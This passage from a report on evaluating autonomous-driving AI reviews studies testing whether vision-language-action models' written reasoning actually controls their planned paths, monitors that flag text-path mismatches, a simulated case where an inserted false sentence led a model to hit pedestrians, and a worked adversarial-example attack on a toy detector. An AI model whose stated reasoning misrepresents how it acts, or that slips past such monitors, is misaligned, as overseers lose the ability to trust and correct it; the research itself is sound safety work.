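| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

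AutoVLA and ORION depended on having some text where the reasoning usually goes, but much less on what the text meant. Changing ORION's written decision moved its path no more than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning, and changing the written decision had the largest effect, at 19.5 per cent.

Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's sentence, which gave the 0.2 per cent figure, moved the path hardly any further than paraphrasing it did. A false sentence can evidently distort the decoder's path, but in most scenes the true one seems to add little to what the decoder already gets from the images and the car's motion. The reason an engineer reads may therefore be correct even though the decoder didn't need it.

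Manalu and colleagues regard 19.5 per cent as weak coupling. The blanking scale makes this hard to judge, because a model with blank cameras still has data on how the car has been moving. The effect can also be compared with how far the path would move if the car followed the new text. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, but if it brakes at 3 m/s² it stops after about 17 metres, so following an instruction to stop would move the end of the path by about 47 metres. The rewritten decisions moved Alpamayo-1.5's end point by an average of 2.09 metres more than the paraphrases did. That is small for a stop but plausible for a change from passing on the left to passing on the right, and the average mixes both kinds of edit. It also measures only distance, so it doesn't show how often the path moved as the new text required.

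The team also removed the object named in the text from the camera images and had AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models generate their text and plan a path again. The new texts no longer mentioned the removed object, but the new path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first generated text describing a nudge to the right around a stopped truck. After the team removed the truck, the model generated text describing a nudge to the left but planned almost the same path as before.

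### Left, right and bends in the road

A simpler test compares a model's unedited text with its path. Manalu and colleagues selected the scenes in which the text specified left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side.

| Model and recordings | Ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" end points |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
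| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

Alpamayo-1.5 did slightly worse than a coin toss, but the side on which a path ends is a poor measure on a curved road. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a scene in which Alpamayo-1.5 generated text saying it would nudge left because of a trash bin. The road bent to the right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of a straight line drawn ahead of the car, which would count as a contradiction under the end-point test. Relative to the centre of its lane, however, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the text described.

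Even a gentle bend can have this effect. A car that follows a bend of radius R for a distance s ends up about s²/(2R) to one side. For a radius of 500 metres and a distance of 60 metres, that is 3.6 metres, more than twice the size of the nudge around the trash bin. If roads bend left and right regardless of which way the car nudges, such errors move the score towards one half, where both Alpamayo models' scores lie.

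The measure is probably fairer to AutoVLA, whose 7-metre gap suggests that many of its "left" and "right" texts refer to turns at junctions. AutoVLA also did well on PhysicalAI-AV, with 66 of 74, so the choice of recordings doesn't explain the difference. The models may have written "left" or "right" in different kinds of scene. A fairer test would measure every path against its lane, as Yu and colleagues do. After excluding faulty texts, they found that 74 of 100 Alpamayo-1.5 paths matched the text, counting manoeuvres of all kinds. The exclusion means the two scores aren't directly comparable, but 71 of 155 probably understates how often this model does what it writes.

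AutoVLA's score does not show that its text controls its path. The model receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", and could use it separately to produce the text and the path. The editing experiment suggests something like this, because inserting another scene's decision hardly moved AutoVLA's path.

### Agreement without control

If the text and the path both respond to a cyclist in the image, they will agree even if editing the text doesn't change the path. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber therefore measured both agreement and control. They tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in CARLA, the driving simulator that supplied ORION's training data.

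The agreement test checked whether the text and the planned change of speed were in the same direction. ORION's text and plan agreed in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement dropped to 13 per cent when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car blocking its lane. Some of this disagreement was due to timing, because the Alpamayo models tended to brake early and kept writing that they should slow down when they were already crawling.

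Editing ORION's text weakened the case that it was the more trustworthy model. On an empty street, the team took a text that ORION had written when it braked and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the distance the model planned to cover in three seconds by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres, nearly twice as much as the original text. The appendix gives slightly different figures with the same pattern.

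The original text recommended keeping speed and following the lane. When the team inserted texts about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light, ORION planned to go about 0.2 metres further. In continuous driving, these texts raised its average speed from 6.45 m/s to more than 8 m/s. ORION's text affects its path, but apparently through learned patterns of words and length that have little to do with meaning. Manalu's results for ORION suggest the same, although that experiment used real recordings.

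The meaning of the written reasoning affected how Alpamayo-1.5 drove. On the same empty street, a sentence about a stationary car in the lane shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.391 metres, and one about a clear road lengthened it by 0.083 metres. When the model drove with the nonexistent car in its text at every step, it covered 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did with its own text. On a second empty route, the model's own text described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it got stuck in all four trials, but it finished all four when given a sentence telling it to accelerate.

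Because the text has this much control, a false sentence can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle in the simulated road and inserted a sentence stating that the road was clear. With its own text, Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped. With the false sentence, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. They conclude that the text has most influence when the obstacle is visually inconspicuous. They did not test cyclists, but a cyclist at the edge of the road may well be inconspicuous enough for a false sentence to be dangerous.

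Requiring faithful text carries a risk, because when the text controls the car's path, mistakes in the text become driving mistakes. Text that doesn't control the path can't cause those mistakes, but an assessor also can't use it to explain what the car does.

### Why the studies disagree about Alpamayo-1.5

Chembu and colleagues' benchmark contains 7,285 questions about causes in nuScenes scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Across 13 models, accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the planned paths. This does not show whether any one model's text controls its path, because a model's reasoning could be wrong and still control the path.

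They tested control directly in a single scene, where the car was accelerating through a green light. They replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with five invented reasons that called for conflicting behaviour, and also hid some of the model's inputs. The path stayed the same whichever inputs they hid. They call the result an existence proof, meaning that it shows the text can fail to affect the path but does not show how often this happens.

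| | Manalu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Real, in the format Alpamayo normally receives | Simulated, unfamiliar to Alpamayo | Real, from nuScenes |
| Scenes | Up to 349 varied driving events | Empty routes, and roads with one obstacle | One green light |
| New text | A different driving decision | An invented obstacle or a clear road | Five conflicting reasons |
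| Effect on one planned path | 0.64 m on average | 0.39 m after 2 seconds, for an invented car | None |
| Effect on a continuous drive | Not tested | 20.1 m after 5.9 seconds | Not tested |

The first two studies both measured an effect of roughly half a metre for a single planned path, although one calls the coupling weak and the other calls it strong. The 20.1 metres built up over continuous driving. The car with the invented obstacle was 2.1 metres behind after two seconds, 10.2 metres after four seconds and 20.1 metres after 5.9 seconds. The gap grew because each new plan started from a slower car whose recent motion also showed braking. In a recording, the car's past motion is fixed and continues to support the original plan.

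The simulator probably also increased the effect. Nguyen and colleagues expect unfamiliar images to give the decoder less useful information and make it rely more on the text, so they treat their figures as upper limits. Empty roads also increase the effect, since their obstacle tests show that a conspicuous car can cancel the influence of the text. The effect also depends on the kind of edit, as an order to stop for a car can change the path much more than a switch from left to right.

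None of this fully explains why Chembu's team found no effect. Their car was accelerating, so its past motion was a reason to keep driving, but the path also stayed the same when they hid that motion. Manalu's result is an average, so the text may do nothing in some scenes, and this may be one of them. The path could also have stayed the same because the new text never reached the decoder. Nguyen's team checked for this kind of error by feeding Alpamayo its own text and confirming that the stored activations were identical to the originals.

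A better comparison would use the same edits on realistic images in continuous driving. NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim reconstructs scenes from real drives, and Alpamayo-1.5 already runs in it. An assessor would want to test many scenes with cyclists at different distances, to find any in which a false sentence in the model's reasoning makes the car drive at a cyclist.

### Training for faithful reasoning

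NVIDIA's reward for matching text and path may already have given the text more control over the path. In Nguyen's experiment, the sentence about a stationary car shortened Alpamayo-R1's planned distance by only 0.066 metres, compared with 0.391 metres for Alpamayo-1.5. The published version of R1 had not gone through reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the only difference between the two models, but Nguyen and colleagues write that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

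Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that it is not enough for a model's written reasoning to match its path. They distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its path. An annotator compared 200 pairs of outputs from two versions of Alpamayo, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without. The version trained with reinforcement learning often planned better paths even when its reasoning was no better, or was worse.

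Their method divides the reasoning into a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a decision (z₃). With o for the model's observations, including the images, and a for the path, they check five pairs:

F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

Each R is 1 if the two items fit together and 0 if they don't, so a single mismatch makes F zero. Suppose the description mentions a cyclist behind a parked van, the justification is that she may pull out, and the decision is to slow down and stay in lane. If the path slows the car but takes it into the oncoming lane, R(z₃, a) is 0. If there is no van in the image, R(o, z₁) is 0. A program that compared only the decision with the path would miss this second mismatch.

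Nobody could check these pairs by hand throughout training, so Foutter's team trained a second network, Pinocchio, to estimate whether they fit, and used its estimates to reward the driving model. They report that faithfulness, by their measure, was 4 per cent higher than with training for a match between text and path, and 18 per cent higher than with training for path accuracy alone. The planned paths remained competitive. On artificially edited images of rare situations, the new model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading existing model.

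The gain over the existing method is small, and reasoning that is consistent with the path does not necessarily control it. Foutter and colleagues show that a model whose path depended on its reasoning would pass all five checks if the checks were perfect. They also point out that a model can pass them all while computing its path another way. Their strictest definition requires the decision to contain everything the path depends on. "Slow down and stay in lane" doesn't describe the shape of the lane, so the decoder still needs the images and can use them to bypass the text.

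Training a model to make its text match its path may also weaken its reasoning. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9 per cent of the questions in CausalDriveBench correctly, while a general-purpose model from the family it was built on answered 70.6 per cent. Another driving model, OpenREAD, was rewarded for correct answers regardless of the path, and it scored only 2.3 percentage points below its own base model. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward for matching text and path ties Alpamayo's reasoning to ordinary driving and so damages it in unusual cases. This hypothesis is based on three models that differ in many other ways, and they did not retrain any of them with a different reward.

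### Checking the text against the path on the road

Engineers can add a monitor, without changing the model, that raises an alarm when the planned path doesn't match the written reasoning. Yu and colleagues tried this on 150 pairs of written reasoning and planned path from Alpamayo-1.5 in AlpaSim.

They first had to discard the faulty texts, because an action that matches a wrong reason is weak evidence. People judged whether each text described the scene correctly, proposed a safe action and made sense. A third of the texts failed, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. One described a vehicle in the next lane as directly ahead. Texts about staying in lane passed in 61 of 75 cases, but texts about changing lanes passed in only 16 of 42. Texts about yielding, which matter most to a cyclist, passed in 3 of 8.

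Of the 100 sound texts, 26 came with a path that didn't match what the text described. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched, so a mismatch is a useful warning that the path may be unsafe.

The simplest monitor imitated the method that NVIDIA used in training, translating the text and the path into a fixed set of actions. It caught 9 of the 26 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms. If NVIDIA's own program is equally inaccurate, Alpamayo-1.5 learned from a very noisy reward. However, Yu and colleagues had to rebuild the program from a description and may not have reproduced it exactly. A better monitor gave a general language model the text, the path and the path's position relative to the lane. With Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the four models they tried, it caught 21 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms.

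When used to warn of danger, the best version flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. A car that braked hard at every alarm would create new hazards. With a smaller language model, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 per cent, but cut the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 per cent.

Speed is another obstacle, since Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second and one of the language models typically took 3.75 seconds per check. Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of writing an answer, took about a tenth of a second but raised 22 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs. The monitor also needs a detailed map of the lanes and, so far, a person to remove the faulty texts beforehand. Yu and colleagues ran it only on stored plans, so they don't know whether acting on its alarms would make the car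 safer. Their results also don't cover Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in August 2026.

### What a consistent text leaves out

Suppose a VLA writes "Slow down for the cyclist ahead", the car slows down, and editing the sentence shows that it influenced the path. An engineer then knows something about how the word "cyclist" led to the braking, but not how the model got from the image to the word. The pale cycle lane, rather than the cyclist, may have prompted it. To find out, she has to edit the image or search the activations.

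The sentence also leaves out quantities. "Nudge left" could describe passing the cyclist at half a metre or at a metre and a half. The sentence gives only one cause, but the path may also depend on the car's past motion or on something unmentioned at the roadside.

The most dangerous omission is a hazard the model hasn't noticed, such as a cyclist. The model writes "Keep your speed, the road is clear" and plans a path that keeps its speed. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans that Yu and colleagues collected from hazardous scenes, 5 matched their text. A monitor that compares only the text with the path would not flag such plans, because the two agree.

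## What testing and mathematical proof can show without an explanation

Anyone who can run a driving model can count the cyclists it fails to detect, without looking inside the model. Its written reasoning doesn't reveal these misses, because it leaves out cyclists the model never detected.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the detector meets n cyclists and misses none of them. If its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent standard rules out every value of p for which a clean run would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value it leaves standing is the solution of

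(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 encounters without a miss, the true rate could still be as high as 3 misses in 10,000. At that rate, a fleet that meets a million cyclists a week would miss 300 of them. One miss among the 10,000 encounters raises the upper bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

The encounters have to be independent, and pictures from the same drive are not. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 10,000 in under 17 minutes, and they may show only a few dozen cyclists. The number of separate cyclists is a safer choice for n, though it is still too high if they all rode down the same street.

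Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of getting through one mile without a death was R = 1 − 0.0000000109. The number of death-free miles needed for a confidence level C is

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

With C = 0.95, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much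 more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate a driverless car's safety before it goes on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until large numbers of them are on the road.

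### Waymo's record

Waymo now has a great many miles on the road. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It takes its crashes from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA. For comparison, it uses police records and mileage estimates for human drivers in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. These are its figures for crashes in which anybody was hurt, whoever was at fault:

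| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between nine crashes and 65, because with nine observed crashes, the 95 per cent range for the long-run average over that distance is about 4 to 17. Across all crash types, Waymo had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. That benchmark includes a correction for human injury crashes that aren't reported to the police, which Waymo assumes are 32 per cent of the total. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

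Waymo's record shows less about deaths. Its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95 per cent. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes that nobody dies and uses the death rate for all American roads.

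An outside study also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Eric Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, used federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin. According to Collision Repair Mag, the Austin figure is based on about 555,000 Waymo miles. At the study's average human rate, a driver would have about two crashes in that distance, so one crash more or less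 would have changed the Austin result greatly.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Teoh's team more or less agrees, calling its own method of classifying crash descriptions unsustainable as fleets grow. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, still wants credible claims data, including repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims, though the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted it with Waymo.

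A more serious objection is that the human average used as the benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, as Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Under the new UN rules, the comparison is with a competent and careful driver, which is a harder test. Waymo uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in its own assessments before release, but it can't turn this into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Slower crashes are also usually milder, and Jacobs notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes.

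Empty cars also lower the injury figures for driverless crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes in the federal data happened with no passenger aboard. Among the crashes Jang compared, somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless ones and 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. Counting only driverless cars with a passenger raised the 28 per cent to 44, so empty seats accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy in empty cars as well, and crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82 per cent rarer. Empty seats can also hardly explain the result for cyclists, who are outside the car.

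The record is therefore strong evidence that these cars have injured far fewer cyclists on these streets than average drivers would have. But it doesn't show how well the cyclist detector works on its own, because Waymo's cars also carry radar and laser scanners, which may have found cyclists that the cameras missed.

### Rare cases, new places and new software

Suppose one cyclist in 10,000 wears a cape that the detector always misses. A test with 10,000 cyclists has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody in such a cape. The bound of 3 misses in 10,000 would still be correct, even though the detector would miss every cyclist wearing one.

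One way to study rare events is to recreate them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one driver at a time. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But people caused these crashes, and no collection of human crashes would have included a vehicle that swerved at a bridge because the grass had ended.

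A good safety record is also limited to the places where the cars drove. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh limited his conclusion to "the areas they operate". None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so its figures contain almost no information about driving in snow. Atlanta does get floods, and Claims Journal reports that Waymo suspended its service there when its cars could not handle them.

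An update to an opaque network may change any of its abilities, so strictly the count of miles driven without a death should restart at zero. If a company replaced its software every two months and drove 20 million miles with each version, the upper bound on the death rate for a version with no deaths would still be 15 per 100 million miles, about fourteen times the human rate.

Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that this is common in road-safety research, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that every release has to pass a separate set of tests before it reaches the road. The pooled miles can show whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries. They support confidence in next month's version only by supporting confidence in how the company tests its releases. That inference is reasonable if the company keeps testing in the same way and the next change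 resembles the earlier ones, but a new network design could invalidate it.

### A proof about the toy detector

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input in a stated range, instead of testing samples. The toy detector is small enough to verify by hand. It gave the picture (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5) a score of 0.405, and any score above zero counts as a cyclist. Suppose dirt on the lens or a change in the light can shift each of the four values by up to 0.05 in either direction.

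The sum inside the first hidden unit is 0.9. The sizes of its four weights add up to 1.8, so the shifts can lower the sum by at most 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.09, to 0.81. The sum inside the second unit is 0.55, and the shifts can lower it by at most 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.10, to 0.45. Both units stay active, so one formula gives the score for every picture in the range:

score = 0.33x1 + 0.72x2 + 1.26x3 − 0.09x4 − 1.5

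The sizes of the multipliers add up to 2.40, so the score can fall by at most 0.05 × 2.40 = 0.12, to 0.285. Because the score stays positive, the detector reports a cyclist for all of the infinitely many pictures in this range, and nobody has to test them.

The proof doesn't establish whether there is a cyclist in the picture. If the third patch shows pale road and the street is empty, the calculation still holds, and the engineer has proved that the detector makes the same mistake throughout the range. To prove that a detector finds cyclists, she would need a formula that separates pictures with a cyclist from pictures without one. No such formula exists, which is why developers train a network. She can prove that the output stays the same within a narrow range around a picture that a person has labelled. If the cyclist moves half a metre to the left, many pixels change by far more than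 0.05, although nothing important about the scene has changed.

### Adversarial examples

The guarantee ends where the score reaches zero, which by the same formula happens when every input shifts by 0.405/2.40, or about 0.169, in the worst direction. Lowering the first three patches by 0.17 and raising the fourth by 0.17 gives (0.83, 0.33, 0.83, 0.67), with a score of −0.003, and the detector no longer reports a cyclist. Such a picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make the output wrong. An attacker who altered only the third patch would have to darken it by 0.32, nearly twice as much, to change the output.

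Real pictures have many more values to change. Suppose a network has 150,528 inputs, each with a multiplier of only 0.001 in the formula that applies near a particular picture. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, moves the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 = 0.59 if all the changes push it the same way. That would be enough to turn a score of 0.405 negative, and no person would see the difference in the picture. If the changes go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.0015.

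This is why random testing rarely finds adversarial examples. An attacker instead uses the gradient, as training does, but changes the picture rather than the weights. One such picture is enough for an assessor to refute a claim that the output is stable in that range. It reveals much less about the ordinary miss rate, because dirt and sensor noise aren't chosen to change the picture in the worst direction, whereas a printed sticker may be. A search that finds no adversarial examples doesn't prove that none exist. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of test problems with counterexamples that are hard to find with the standard gradient search.

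### How large a network can engineers verify?

Proofs get harder with size because hidden units no longer all stay active. If a unit's sum can be positive or negative within the range, the network follows a different formula in each case, and twenty such units can produce about a million combinations. Verifiers avoid listing every combination by calculating with rough limits. For the toy detector, the roughest method takes the lowest value of each unit separately, 0.81 and 0.45, and gets a lowest score of 1.2 × 0.81 + 1.5 × 0.45 − 1.5 = 0.147. The true minimum is higher, at 0.285, because a brighter first patch raises one unit and lowers the other, so both cannot be at their lowest at once.

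With shifts of 0.1 the rough method gives −0.111, so it can't prove anything, even though the true minimum is 0.165 and the detector is still right. The verifier then has to tighten its limits or split the range into smaller pieces and check each one, until it succeeds or runs out of time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems set for these tools in the 2026 round of an annual competition. For each problem, a tool received a network, a property and a time limit, and had to prove the property or produce a counterexample. The largest network was VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million weights. Tools had six hours for its 18 problems, an average of 20 minutes each. Some of these problems allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. A problem's inclusion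 in the competition does not mean that any tool solved it.

The networks closest to driving were much smaller. Kaulen and colleagues describe an object detector whose designers replaced its main image network with a far smaller one and reduced the pictures to 52 by 52 pixels. At that resolution, a camera with a 60-degree view would show a cyclist 40 metres away as about two pixels tall. The two vision transformers had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights. A VLA contains a language model, which typically has billions of weights.

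A team at Stony Brook University has tried to address the lack of a definition of what a picture shows by using two neural networks. One draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and the other estimates the distance from the drawing. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance, for every distance and every variation of the scene within certain limits. This is much closer to what an assessor wants to know. But the first network learned from examples what a vehicle at a given distance looks like, so the definition is itself a set of weights. The proof also covers only drawings, not camera pictures.

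Verification suits networks whose inputs have defined meanings. The competition includes 45 small networks that advise aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the aircraft's situation, so engineers can specify what the advice should be for a given case. They could write similar requirements for a planner that receives "cyclist, 14 metres ahead", but not for the detector that identifies the cyclist from raw sensor data.

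The verifiers are programs too, and they can be wrong. Rounding errors can change the result in cases that lie very close to the limit. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one. The tool that came second in 2026 was built largely by an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, over two months. An assessor who accepts its proofs would also want evidence that the tool is reliable.

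### Safeguards while the car is driving

Engineers can also accept that the detector will sometimes fail and add protection that doesn't depend on knowing why.

A second sensor, such as radar, can detect something solid 14 metres ahead without recognising it as a cyclist. If the camera misses one cyclist in 1,000, the radar misses one in 100, and the two fail independently, both miss one in 100,000. But if a tenth of the camera's misses are cyclists hidden behind vans, and the radar can't detect them either, the car misses at least one in 10,000. Shared causes of failure usually matter more than the sensors' separate error rates. Engineers also have to decide whether one sensor can trigger the brakes alone. If either can, the car brakes for false alarms from both. SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians, required both the radar and the camera network to respond, so the car wouldn't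 brake if either missed a pedestrian.

A detector of unfamiliar input compares each picture, or the activations it produces, with those from training, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold is hard to set because, at ten pictures a second, an alarm on even 1 per cent of ordinary pictures would mean one every ten seconds. The detector may well flag snow or a cracked lens. It can easily fail to flag a cyclist on dark asphalt if the training pictures contained plenty of both but never together. It can also fail to flag an adversarial example, which is designed to be very close to a familiar picture.

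Rule-based limits check the planned path after the network has produced it. A rule might require the car to be able to stop before it reaches any object on its list, with the stopping distance given by

distance = v × t + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 10 m/s, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs 5 + 10 = 15 metres. If a cyclist has stopped 14 metres ahead, the rule orders the car to brake, whatever the network planned. Engineers can read this rule and prove things about it. It does nothing for a cyclist who isn't on the list, and on ice, where the deceleration might be 1 m/s², the true distance is 55 metres. Rules also need assumptions about other people. A rule that allowed for every cyclist to swerve into the car's path at any moment would never let the car overtake one.

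These safeguards can work well, but they can also hide a planner's mistakes, as the emergency brakes did in the tests of CW-Net. Developers therefore need to record every intervention and count it as a failure of the planner.

### Is an explanation necessary?

Some people think that good enough results make an explanation unnecessary. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked, while plausible theories have supported treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that careful tests of accuracy deserve more weight than explanations. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Wired in 2018 that it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on explanations. He said that people can't explain most of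 what they do, and that regulators should judge a self-driving car by whether it has fewer accidents than a human driver.

Waymo's record is the best evidence for this position. Nobody has published a full explanation of what its networks compute, but its cars have injured far fewer cyclists than average drivers would have. If a regulator had required one before allowing the cars on the road, more people would probably have been hurt.

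The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because an aspirin tablet bought today contains the same substance as the tablets in the trials, whereas a car may receive new weights next month. The crash record also comes too late for an assessor's decision, since somebody had to approve the first driverless cars before they had driven any driverless miles. Hinton compares networks with people, but a driving examiner has long experience of other people and no equivalent experience of networks.

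The opposing view is that tests can't cover every situation on an open road, and that someone who knows how a system works can make justified claims about cases nobody has tried. For instance, reading the evolved formula v*v/10 was enough to show that it would fail on ice. Once Pomerleau knew that ALVINN was following the grass, he could expect trouble on any road without a grass verge. Kurd and Kelly's objection to relying on test results and Rudin's case for interpretable models also support this view.

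This argument is right about knowledge of the mechanism, but no current method provides that knowledge for a driving network. Attribution maps can miss a decisive input, and a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect. An assessor who applies a wrong explanation to untested streets may be worse off than one who admits she doesn't know. ALVINN is an awkward example for this side too, because Pomerleau found its shortcut by a form of testing.

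Each side could do more to make its case. Those who rely on test results would have to show that the tested encounters resemble future ones, that there are enough of them for the harm in question, and that the evidence still applies after an update. To address the last point, a manufacturer could publish the crash rate it predicts from internal tests before each release, and the actual rate afterward. After a dozen releases, outsiders could judge how much to trust the next prediction.

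Those who want explanations would have to show that looking inside a network reveals weaknesses that outside testing misses. A test could give two teams the same cyclist detector and the same number of working hours. One team would be allowed to inspect the activations, and the other only to edit pictures and observe the output. Each team would write down the conditions in which it expects the detector to miss more cyclists, and a third party would then measure the misses in a city that neither team has seen. The sparse-autoencoder studies of driving planners did not make this comparison. If the inspecting team's predictions were no better, an assessor would do well to spend those hours editing more pictures.

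## Reconstructing why a system failed after a crash

A car that has passed its tests can still crash, and an investigator then has to explain the failure from what the car recorded. On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road away from any crosswalk. A safety driver was at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which does not assign blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the driving system in more detail.

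Uber's modular system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar (a laser scanner), labelled them, predicted their paths and planned the car's path. The logs therefore contain a label and a predicted path for Herzberg at every stage.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was walking towards that lane from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
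|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and the left lane | None |
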